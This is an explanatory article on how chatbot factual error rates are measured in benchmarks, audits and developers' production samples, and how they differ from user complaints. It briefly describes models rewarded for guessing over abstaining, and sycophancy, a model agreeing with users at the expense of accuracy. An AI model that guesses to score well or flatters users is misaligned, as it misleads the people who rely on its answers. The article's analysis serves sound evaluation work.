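# How often chatbots make factual errors, and how often users say they do

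## What is counted: errors, perceived errors and complaints

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions using a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and then produces new text piece by piece. This process does not guarantee that the new text is true. An answer may give a wrong date, credit a book to the wrong author, or describe a law that does not exist. Users notice some of these errors and complain about some of those they notice, but they also occasionally complain about correct answers.

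Researchers measure how often a chatbot is wrong by checking its answers against reliable sources. Counting how often users say it is wrong gives a different figure, and neither figure can replace the other. In the worked example below, they differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Errors, hallucinations and abstentions

A factual error is a statement in an answer that proves false when checked against reliable sources. The more popular term, "hallucination", has a less settled meaning. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Its example is a widely used chatbot that gave three different titles, all wrong, for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the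 post, attributes such statements to guessing, which training and testing reward over admitting not to know. In this usage, a hallucination is roughly a factual error that the model presents as fact.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination differently, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input. It treats whether the output is true of the world as a separate matter, called factuality. Suppose someone in late 2024 asks a model whose training data end in September 2023 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo, 2021. The answer is false, because Paris had held the Games by then, but it matches the training data, so *HalluLens* counts it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. Conversely, if a user supplies a document that gives a false location for the 2024 Games and asks what the document says, the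 answer "Paris" is true but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tries to reconcile the competing definitions. It defines hallucination as an inaccurate internal model of some "world" that shows up in the output, and calls for every evaluation to specify the world it checks against, whether that is a knowledge base or a single source document. For factual errors, that world is the real one, as far as reliable sources describe it.

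The measured error rate depends a good deal on what counts as an error. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) took 400 conversations, each with two answers, from a public collection of real chatbot conversations held between April and August 2023. Their annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4%. Only 157 answers, or 19.6%, were labelled as contradicting facts. Another 85 did not fit the user's request (someone asked how to make amphetamines and got a description of the drug), and 9 were inconsistent with their own context. The 19.6% may be slightly low, since each bad answer received a single label and an answer that missed the request could also contain a false statement. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a chance-corrected score of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models are three years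 old, so neither percentage is a guide to current ones.

An abstention is a reply in which the model says that it does not know or declines to answer, but some replies are hard to classify. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, classes replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of questions that have no proper answer, also counts replies that point out what is wrong with the question, but not replies that answer it as written without enough caveats.

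A chatbot's error rate depends on whether the total includes questions it declined to answer. OpenAI reported that its model gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26% of a set of short factual questions and abstained on 52%. Its error rate was therefore 26% of all the questions, but about 54% of those it answered.

### Statements, answers, conversations and users

An error rate also needs a unit. The claim-level error rate is the number of false statements divided by all checkable statements. The response-level error rate is the number of answers with at least one error divided by all answers checked. The rate can also be the share of conversations that contained an error, or the share of users who ever encountered one. A larger unit contains more statements that could be false, so the same errors give a higher percentage.

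Simple probability links the levels. Suppose that a share p of statements is false and that an answer contains n statements. Suppose also that errors are independent, meaning that one false statement does not make the next more or less likely to be false. The chance that all n statements are true is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each statement has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer of 10 statements has an 18% chance of containing an error and an answer of 30 statements has a 45% chance.

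An experiment on a different subject offers a way to test this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, wanted to know whether people resist a persuasive chatbot once they learn what it is trying to do. Each of 1,500 UK adults held one short conversation with a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, whose instructions were to win them over to a policy with facts and evidence. The researchers then had one language model pick out the checkable claims and another compare each claim with web sources and score it from 0 to 100. Scores above 50 counted as accurate. (An automated grader makes mistakes of its own, although in earlier work with the same procedure its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.)

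Of 12,681 claims, 545 scored 50 or lower. The table gives the error rate for each unit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not publish a rate per message, but the counts limit what it could be, because every affected conversation has at least one affected message and there cannot be more affected messages than inaccurate claims.

| Unit | With an inaccurate claim | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 545 | 12,681 | 4.3% |
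| Chatbot messages | 367 to 545 | 6,324 | 5.8% to 8.6% |
| Conversations with any checkable claim | 367 | 1,448 | 25.3% |
| All participants, one conversation each | 367 | 1,500 | 24.5% |

It is fair to say both that about 4% of this chatbot's claims were inaccurate and that a quarter of the people who talked to it heard something inaccurate. Both figures depend on the cut-off for accuracy. Of the 545 claims counted as inaccurate, 284 scored exactly 50, which may well mean that the grader could not decide. If those are counted as accurate, the claim-level rate falls to 2.1%.

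The 1,448 conversations averaged 8.8 claims. With p at 4.3%, the formula, which assumes that errors are independent, predicts that about 32% of the conversations would contain an error. The actual share was about 25%, with 1,081 conversations free of inaccurate claims. The errors seem to cluster, so that a conversation with one inaccurate claim is more likely than average to contain another.

Some of that shortfall arises because conversations differed in length. The median conversation had only 7 claims, and a minority of long ones pulled the average up. At the same error rate, fewer conversations contain an error when claims are spread unevenly than when they are spread evenly. For a conversation with 7 claims, the formula gives 26%, which is close to the observed share. The right prediction is therefore below 32%, but the published averages aren't enough to work out how far below. The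 topics give better evidence that errors cluster. Accuracy across the 60 policy issues ranged from 83.5% to 99.3%, a wider spread than chance would be likely to produce, so the topic alone changed a conversation's odds of containing an error.

Hallucinations clustered in some of the conversations that Ren and colleagues annotated, and length cannot explain this because every conversation had exactly two answers. Hallucinations appeared in 31.4% of answers. If they had occurred independently, 53% of conversations would have contained at least one, but the annotators found them in only 40.8%. Their totals imply that both answers contained hallucinations in 88 conversations, compared with about 39 expected by chance.

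Errors also cluster within single answers, though the evidence is thin. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) describes a test in which three tools answered questions about a fixed set of documents, and 12 of the 40 answers contained a hallucination. Those 12 answers usually contained several, with an average of 4 for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT, or about 31 hallucinations in all. If those had been distributed at random over the 40 answers, about 22 answers would have contained at least one.

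The formula therefore gives a rough upper limit on the response-level error rate for a given claim-level error rate and average response length. The actual rate is lower because errors cluster in the same responses.

Answer length matters again when a developer compares two models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. Some gap between the two figures would arise even if answers stayed the same length. If each answer makes 10 claims, cutting the share of false claims by a third, from 10% to 6.7%, cuts the share of answers with an error by less than a quarter, from 65% to 50%.

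In the system card for GPT-5.5, the document that reports the new model's test results, OpenAI gave an improvement over GPT-5.4 of 23% per claim but only 3% per response, again on flagged conversations, which are not typical of ordinary use. OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.5 making more factual claims in each response, and the arithmetic supports this. If both models had made the same number of claims per response and errors were independent, a 23% improvement per claim could shrink to 3% per response only if about 98% of GPT-5.4's responses had contained an error. This calculation assumes that OpenAI's phrase "23% more likely to be factually correct" means 23% fewer false claims. Responses with more claims have more chances to include an error, though they may still be more useful.

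The definition of an error sometimes changes with the unit. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that accompanied GPT-5, the claim-level rate covers all incorrect claims, but the response-level rate covers only responses with a "major" incorrect claim, so the formula cannot convert one rate into the other.

A user's chance of having received an error rises quickly with the number of questions they ask. If 5% of responses contain an error and errors are independent, someone who asks 20 questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one. At that rate, most regular users could have received a wrong answer, whether or not they know it.

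### From an error to a complaint

A real error produces a complaint only if the user notices it and bothers to report it. An error can also spread when a user posts a screenshot of an absurd answer for thousands of people to see, or believes a false statement and passes it on without complaining.

Complaints have a second source in correct answers that the user takes to be wrong. An equation for complaints needs both. From here on, p stands for the response-level error rate, and three more quantities come in:

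- d, the noticing rate: the share of real errors that the user recognises as errors;
- f, the false alarm rate: the share of correct answers that the user takes to be wrong;
- r, the reporting rate: the share of perceived errors that the user reports or complains about.

A perceived error is an answer that the user believes to be wrong, whether or not it is. Real errors contribute pd to the total and correct answers contribute (1 − p)f, so

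perceived errors = pd + (1 − p)f

complaints = r × [pd + (1 − p)f].

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 5%, d 20%, f 1% and r 2%. Out of a million answers, 50,000 contain an error, and users notice 10,000 of them. The other 950,000 answers are correct, but users take 9,500 of those to be wrong. That makes 19,500 perceived errors, or 1.95% of all answers, and nearly half of the perceived errors are false alarms. Users report 2% of the 19,500, which comes to 390 complaints per million answers. Of these, 200 concern real errors, one for every 250 errors.

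Although the false alarm rate is only 1%, compared with a noticing rate of 20%, it adds many complaints because it applies to the 95% of answers that are correct. It also makes complaints fall by a smaller proportion than errors. If the developer halves the error rate to 2.5% and nothing else changes, complaints fall only from 390 to 295 per million, and they would still be 200 per million if the chatbot made no errors.

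In principle one can run the equation backwards and estimate errors from complaints. With C for complaints per answer, rearranging gives

p = (C/r − f) / (d − f).

With the invented values, the formula gives p = 5%, as it should, but the result depends heavily on f, the false alarm rate. For the same 390 complaints, assuming f is 1.5% gives an estimate that 2.4% of answers contained an error, while assuming 0.5% gives 7.4%. A count of complaints is therefore a rather poor guide to the error rate until someone has separately measured how users judge correct answers.

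The equation makes two simplifications that probably matter. It uses one reporting rate for both kinds of perceived error, although a user who is sure of a mistake may be more likely to report it than one who has doubts. It also uses one noticing rate for all errors, although users presumably notice a problem more easily in an answer with four false statements than in an answer with one. Both rates could vary by group if the calculation were done separately for each group and the results added. If a company counts flagged conversations, p must also be a rate per conversation.

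### Five explanations of a gap

A chatbot with a low checked error rate may draw many complaints, and one with a high rate may draw hardly any. The number of complaints cannot show why, because very different situations can produce the same number. For example, a chatbot that made no errors but had a false alarm rate of 1.95% would also draw 390 complaints per million answers. There are five possible explanations, and more than one may apply. Telling them apart takes separate evidence on errors and on users' judgments.

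1. Errors are common, and complaints reflect a high error rate, however incompletely.
2. Errors are rare but use is vast, so that even one bad answer in a thousand makes a million bad answers out of a billion.
3. Errors fall mostly on certain questions, models or users, so that an average describes almost nobody's experience.
4. Users misjudge answers, by missing real errors, by taking correct answers for wrong ones, or both.
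5. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy, alters both the number of errors and the users' perception of them, so that p, d and f all move together.

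## Error rates from questions chosen by testers

One way to estimate the error rate p is to ask a chatbot questions with known answers. The tester picks a subject, writes the questions and an answer key, and decides which models to test and whether they may search the web. A person or another language model then compares each reply with the key, and the error rate is the share of replies that don't match it.

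That rate describes the tester's questions. Suppose that questions come in several types, that a model has an error rate e on each type, and that each type makes up a share w of all the questions. The overall error rate is then a weighted average:

overall error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + ...

The same model can have very different error rates in a test, where the tester chooses the questions, and in ordinary use, where people ask whatever they want to know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 2% of everyday questions wrong and 40% of obscure ones. Its error rate would be 21% on a test in which half the questions are obscure, but 3.9% for users who ask one obscure question in every twenty.

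Asking more questions chosen the same way reduces the effect of chance on the measured error rate, but the tester's choices still determine how much each type of question counts toward it.

### Tests of recall and the reward for guessing

In a closed-book test, a model has to answer from what it learned in training, without searching the web. SimpleQA, compiled by OpenAI, is a widely used set of questions. They are difficult, and each has a single correct answer, so a reply can be marked right, wrong or not attempted.

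The figures given earlier for OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, 26% wrong answers and 52% abstentions, come from SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues compared that model with an older one, o4-mini, which would rank slightly higher by accuracy because it answered 24% of the questions correctly, compared with 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini abstained on only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, almost three times as many as the newer model.

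Many rankings reward guessing because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than an abstention. For example, a model that names a random date when asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, and over thousands of such questions it will outscore a model that answers "I don't know". Developers who want a high ranking have a reason to build models that guess.

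If each error loses a point, a guess with probability q of being right scores q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and guessing a birthday at random loses nearly a full point. Under this rule, o4-mini would score 24 − 75 = −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26 = −4, so gpt-5-thinking-mini would score much higher despite its lower accuracy.

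The deduction for an error should depend on how much worse it is than no answer. If a model lost three points for each error, guessing would raise its expected score only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. That penalty might suit questions about drug doses better than trivia. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests with such penalties won't change much while hundreds of others still measure only accuracy, so they want the main rankings to change their scoring.

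### How to read AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a paper by Declan Jackson and colleagues, introduced a test that does penalise wrong guesses. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. According to the company's *AA-Omniscience* page, the first version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health, business and software engineering. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources. The main score runs from −100 to 100, where 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones, and abstentions are not penalised.

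When the test came out in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Scores have since risen a lot. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision launched in October 2026.

Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. This is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong, but it leaves out every question that the model answered correctly:

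hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know. To turn it into a share of all questions, one multiplies it by the share that the model did not answer correctly:

share of all questions answered wrongly = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in version 1.1, at 68%, and a main score of 46. If the main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the scoring rules imply, the model got about 22% of all questions wrong. Those wrong answers make up about 69% of the 32% it did not answer correctly. A reader who saw only the 69% could mistake it for the share of all questions the model got wrong.

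Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%. Combined with its main score of 54, this implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and just under 5% wrongly. It answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but made less than a quarter as many errors.

The table gives three error rates for each of the four models. The SimpleQA figures come from Kalai and colleagues. The AA-Omniscience figures are calculated from the published scores, and a row may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. The two tests use different questions, so the upper rows cannot be compared with the lower ones.

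| Model and test | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Abstained or partial | Wrong, of questions answered | Hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% | 11% |

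A model can have a low hallucination rate without much knowledge. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, which gave a wrong answer to only 1% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues explain why a low rate may be easier for a small model to achieve. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline to answer a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

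The history of AA-Omniscience also shows how much an error rate depends on the choice of questions. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed "saturated" questions, presumably those that most models now get right. Most models' scores fell, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the new question set, not to a decline in the models. Removing easy questions keeps a test useful for ranking models, but it also keeps the error rate from settling at a low level.

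Memorised answers do not seem to distort the results much. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models, average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

Artificial Analysis' accuracy and hallucination figures come from difficult questions that test recall, and the hallucination rate excludes all correct answers. The figures therefore don't measure how often chatbots make errors in everyday use, although a post on Voronoi, a site for data graphics, claimed that they show "what users encounter in real-world deployments".

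### News

Other testers ask the chatbots that the public uses questions about a single subject, often with web search on. These audits are closer to ordinary use than a closed-book test, but their results vary widely, even on the same subject. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated, according to the same Voronoi post. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that six chatbots answered 88.1% of news questions correctly, a failure rate of 11.9%.

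The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. An answer can misrepresent a news story without stating anything false. Suzgun and colleagues tested only whether a chatbot could pick the correct option out of five.

For 14 days in February 2026, researchers collected each day's articles from six regional services of BBC News, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, used them to write 25 multiple-choice questions per region per day. The questions asked about details such as a figure, a place or an exact quote, and the wrong options included near misses. The chatbots each answered all 2,100 questions with web search on, for a total of 12,600 answers.

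The average error rate varied little from day to day, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, but individual chatbots' error rates differed a lot. Gemini 3 Flash got 4.4% of the questions wrong, GPT-5 got 15%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 31%. Each chatbot counts for a sixth of the average, regardless of how many people use it. Without GPT-4o mini, the average would be 8.1%.

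Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 137 cases, the error was not factual: the chatbot had found the right information but did not give its choice in the required format. Without them, the error rate is 10.8%.

In another 490 cases, the chatbot found a source on the right topic that gave different details from the BBC article. One question, for example, asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article put it at 7%, but English-language sources gave 10–12%, and chatbots answered from those. Suzgun and colleagues regard such an answer as wrong about the specific claim but defensible as general knowledge. If none of these cases counted as errors, the rate would fall to 6.9%. That is probably too low, since some of the alternative sources must have been out of date or about something slightly different. The sorting was also uncertain,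 because all three models agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, with many search results. At the request of the *New York Times*, Oumi, a company that sells tools for building and checking AI models, tested them by typing SimpleQA questions into Google Search. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives the number of searches as 4,326. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote them, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. Search results made the questions fairly easy, whereas o4-mini got three out of four wrong without them.

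Oumi checked only whether an overview contained the right answer to the question. An overview that gave the correct date and then added a false detail still counted as correct, so the share of overviews with at least one factual error may have been higher than the remaining 9%.

Oumi also reported that only 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited, and that a third of all individual claims lacked support. Oumi calls an unsupported claim a hallucination, but such a claim may well be true, because an overview can state a fact correctly and link to a page that doesn't mention it. The overviews were more accurate with Gemini 3 than with Gemini 2, but The Decoder reported that the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the links rose from 37% to 56%. Some of the missing support may be an artefact of the method, since Oumi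 could not see exactly what text Google supplies to the model.

Google said the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson objected that people don't search for the sort of thing in SimpleQA's questions, and that some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong. Google prefers a version of SimpleQA that has checked answers and about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other.

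That reply only partly resolves the problem with the reference answers, because three points is a third of a 9% error rate. It does not address the objection about what people search for. The Decoder notes that a 9% error rate at Google's scale would mean millions of wrong answers an hour. This holds only if people's searches are about as hard as SimpleQA's questions and produce an overview about as often, and Oumi's experiment tested neither assumption.

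### Money and consumer advice

One of the highest error rates in recent audits is the 57% that Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) reported for AI models' financial advice. Several articles repeated the figure that September, including Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). Saturn is a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, so it has a commercial interest in how general-purpose chatbots compare with its product.

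According to Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks*, Saturn had an experienced paraplanner (someone who does research and prepares reports for financial advisers) put 121 questions about money in the UK to 18 models. Each model answered each question five times, giving 10,890 answers. The 57% figure excludes one model that its developer had since retired.

An answer passed only if it included everything a qualified adviser would think essential, whether a figure, a deadline, a rule or a warning. The 57% failure rate therefore includes both wrong and incomplete answers, and incomplete answers seem to have been the larger group. Of the failures, 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). A further 6.1%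 invented rules and 2.3% gave out-of-date guidance. Randall does not break down the other 36.1%.

These shares allow a rough estimate of how many answers contained a factual error, assuming each failure has one label and the incomplete answers contained no false statements. Invented rules and out-of-date guidance account for 8.4% of failures, or about 5% of all answers. If all the failures in the remaining 36.1% also contained false statements, the estimate would rise to about 25% of all answers, which is still well below 57%. The true share could be higher, because an answer that omits a deadline may also get a tax rate wrong.

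An incomplete answer can do harm. One chatbot, asked which debts to pay off first, recommended those with the highest interest rates. It did not mention that in the UK, unpaid rent or council tax (a local property tax) can have much worse consequences than an unpaid credit card balance. The advice may be sensible about interest, but someone who followed it could lose their home. Another chatbot made a clear factual error when it told a student that her loan repayments would stop if she left the UK permanently, a rule that does not exist.

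In September 2025, Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools, and concluded that the answers contained far too many inaccurate and misleading statements. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes one of the questions, which was about how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". ChatGPT gave advice without correcting the figure, although the allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, is £20,000. People do make mistakes like this, but the test doesn't measure how often, because a tester wrote the question.

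### What pushes the figures up and down

Audits differ from one another in several ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Comparisons within a single study are more informative because the testers kept most other things the same. The table gives the share of questions that the chatbots did not answer correctly or, for Oumi, the share of overviews that did not meet its standard.

| What differed | Lower figure | Higher figure | Study |
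|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 13% with five options | 29–30% without options | Suzgun and colleagues |
| Web search | 3–11% with search | 39–49% without search | Suzgun and colleagues |
| Language | 9–11% in five languages | 21% in Hindi | Suzgun and colleagues |
| Wording | 4–12% for accurate questions | 30–81% for questions with a false detail | Suzgun and colleagues |
| Difficulty | 46% for the easiest questions | 88% for hard questions | Saturn, as given by Randall |
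| Type of model | 49% for paid models | 63% for free models | Saturn, as given by Randall |
| Standard for an answer | 9% without the correct answer | 61% not both correct and fully supported | Oumi |

Multiple-choice questions lower the error rate by more than lucky guesses can explain. Suzgun and colleagues asked the chatbots one day's questions with and without answer options, which gave 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 71% without. If the chatbots had guessed at random among the five options whenever they didn't know the answer, they would have needed to know about 84% of the answers, not 71%, to score 86.9%. The options probably also help by showing what sort of answer is expected. For example, a chatbot that has found three different casualty figures can check which of them is among the options.

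In the finance study, failure rates depended a good deal on difficulty. On hard questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures, the best model, Claude Opus 5, failed 67% of the time, and Professional Adviser reports that some models failed 99% of the time. On questions of general financial literacy that needed no calculation, chatbots still failed 46% of the time, probably more because of the strict pass standard than because the questions were difficult. Saturn could have obtained any overall failure rate between 46% and 88% from the same models by changing the mix of easy and hard questions.

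The choice of model can raise or lower the measured error rate. Of the free models Saturn tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, failing 82% of the time, and ChatGPT-5.6 Luna did best, failing 56% of the time. An average across models is a poor measure of what people experience unless it is weighted by how many people use each one. Audits also become outdated quickly. Suzgun and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in February 2026, and by the autumn Artificial Analysis and others were ranking their successors. Newer models usually do better, so an old audit probably overstates the current error rate on the same questions.

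Chatbots make fewer errors on clear questions with a single correct answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that in real use, a model cannot determine the answer to some questions, because the information is unavailable or the question is ambiguous. Testers tend to remove such questions because they cannot write an answer key for them. Suzgun and colleagues stated the date in every question, asked for one precise fact, and relied on the BBC, whose articles are easy to find through search engines. When they instead changed a detail in the question to something false, one chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

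For these reasons, Suzgun and colleagues expect accuracy in real use to be close to their result for questions without answer options, or lower. They may be right, but accuracy could also be higher, because they designed the questions so that, ideally, only someone who had read the source material could answer them. Many people who ask a chatbot about the news probably want to know roughly what happened, which is easier to get right than a detail like the number of detainees in an article's fourth paragraph. Whether the test overstates or understates the error rate in ordinary use depends on how often people ask each kind of question, and measuring that requires a sample of real conversations.

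## Error rates from samples of real conversations

The most direct way to measure how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use is to check its answers in a random sample of real conversations. A random sample contains roughly the same mix of easy and hard questions that people ask, so testers don't have to guess it. But developers hold nearly all of these conversations and keep them private, so most published estimates come from the developers themselves.

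### From a sample to an error rate

A deployed chatbot's production traffic is the real conversations people have with it. Estimating an error rate for these conversations takes up to seven steps.

1. Define the population. "All ChatGPT conversations in June" may or may not include business accounts, languages other than English and requests for code, and each choice changes the result.
2. Draw a random sample. About 1,800 answers are enough to measure an error rate of 5% to within one percentage point either way, with 95% confidence, even if the population runs to billions.
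3. Remove personal data. This protects users, but it can also remove what a question was about, such as the name of a local doctor.
4. Pick out the answers that contain checkable statements. A poem or a cover letter may contain none.
5. Replay the prompts on the model under test. The developer gives the new model a conversation up to the user's last message and has it write the next reply. To measure a model already in use, the developer can skip this step and check the original answers.
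6. Grade the answers by comparing their claims with reliable sources.
7. Weight the results back to the population.

The last step matters when the developer has deliberately sampled some types of question more heavily, usually because they are rare and a random sample would contain too few of them. The developer corrects for this with the same weighted average as before, multiplying each type's error rate by its share of traffic and adding up the results.

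Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer checks 300 answers of each of three types.

| Type of request | Share of traffic | Answers with an error | Error rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and coding | 60% | 3 of 300 | 1% | 0.6% |
| Everyday questions | 30% | 12 of 300 | 4% | 1.2% |
| Specialist questions | 10% | 45 of 300 | 15% | 1.5% |
| All | 100% | 60 of 900 | 6.7% unweighted | 3.3% |

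The unweighted rate is twice the true rate because specialist questions make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the traffic. The shares used for weighting must also match the unit of the error rate. A response-level rate uses each question type's share of all answers, while a claim-level rate uses its share of all claims, which gives more weight to question types with long factual answers.

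The same table shows that an error rate can change even when the model does not. If specialist questions grew to 20% of traffic and writing and coding shrank to 50%, the overall rate would rise from 3.3% to 4.7%. If the developer reported only on questions, the rate would be 6.75%.

### OpenAI's estimate for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives error rates for four models on "prompts representative of real ChatGPT production conversations". Two of them, gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor o3, reason at length before they answer. The other two, gpt-5-main and its predecessor GPT-4o, answer faster. All four could browse the web, and a language model with web access graded their answers.

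The first three columns of figures come from OpenAI's chart of the results. The last column follows from them, assuming the claim-level rate pools the claims from all the answers.

| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | False claims per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 112 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 63 |
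| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 101 |

The gains over the older models are large, and they don't come from saying much less. Per answer, gpt-5-thinking made 70% fewer false claims than o3 and 6% fewer correct ones.

OpenAI did not publish the share of answers with any factual error, major or minor, but a range can be calculated from the chart. For gpt-5-thinking, the share is at least 4.8%, the share with a major error, and at most about 34%, because 34 false claims can affect at most 34 answers out of 100. For o3, the lower limit is 22%, and the formula for independent errors gives a rough upper limit of 70%. Where each model falls in its range depends heavily on how many of its false claims were minor.

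There is also no single figure for ChatGPT as a whole. ChatGPT sends each message to one of the GPT-5 models, and smaller versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit. If gpt-5-main had written 80% of the answers and gpt-5-thinking the rest, about 10% of answers would have contained a major error. OpenAI did not publish the actual split, and the true average would also depend on which questions went to which model.

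OpenAI calls the prompts representative but gives no sample size, dates or list of languages, and does not explain how it drew the sample. It also does not say whether answers without factual claims count toward the total. If they do, poems and cover letters lower the response-level rate; otherwise, the rate applies only to answers that state facts, and the rate for all answers is lower.

The production figures cover only models with browsing enabled, which is ChatGPT's default. Many companies that build OpenAI's models into their own products don't use browsing, so to cover that use OpenAI tested the models on public question sets. The results suggest that browsing greatly reduces errors. On FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people, the claim-level error rates of seven models without browsing ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing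 Disabled)*. With browsing, the rates of the five models in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* ranged from 1.0% to 5.7%. Biographies are a small part of what people ask for, so these figures can't replace the missing production rate for models without browsing.

### Why GPT-5's own figures changed

The addendum for the next release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), covers topics such as disallowed content and mental health but has no figures on factual errors. OpenAI published such figures for GPT-5.1 a month later, in December 2025, when it compared that model with GPT-5 and the new GPT-5.2.

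OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test much like the one from August. The prompts are again representative of production conversations, a language model with web access grades the answers, and the results are the share of false claims and the share of answers with a major error. The values in the December rows below come from Lyubimova, who reported on the charts for the website AIgazine.

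| Model | Date of test results | False claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level error rate fell by three quarters between the two tests, while its response-level error rate rose by half. A better model would not explain this, since it would have lowered both rates, and harder questions probably would not either, since they would have raised both.

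One likely explanation is that the grader divided answers into more claims in December, either because it split them more finely or because the answers were longer. In August, GPT-5 Thinking's answers had about 7.5 claims each. If that were still true in December, an error rate of 1.1% would mean about 8 false claims per 100 answers. But 7.3 of those 100 answers had a major error, so nearly every false claim would have to be major and in a different answer. That seems unlikely, because in August there were about 34 false claims per 100 answers, and fewer than 5 of those answers had a major error. OpenAI may also have changed what it counts as a major error.

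Other changes could have contributed. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models come from their latest versions, which may differ from the ones it tested at launch. It may also have drawn new prompts, and the mix of questions could have changed. OpenAI has not published enough detail to separate these causes. Comparing August's 4.5% with December's 0.8% would therefore greatly exaggerate the progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2.

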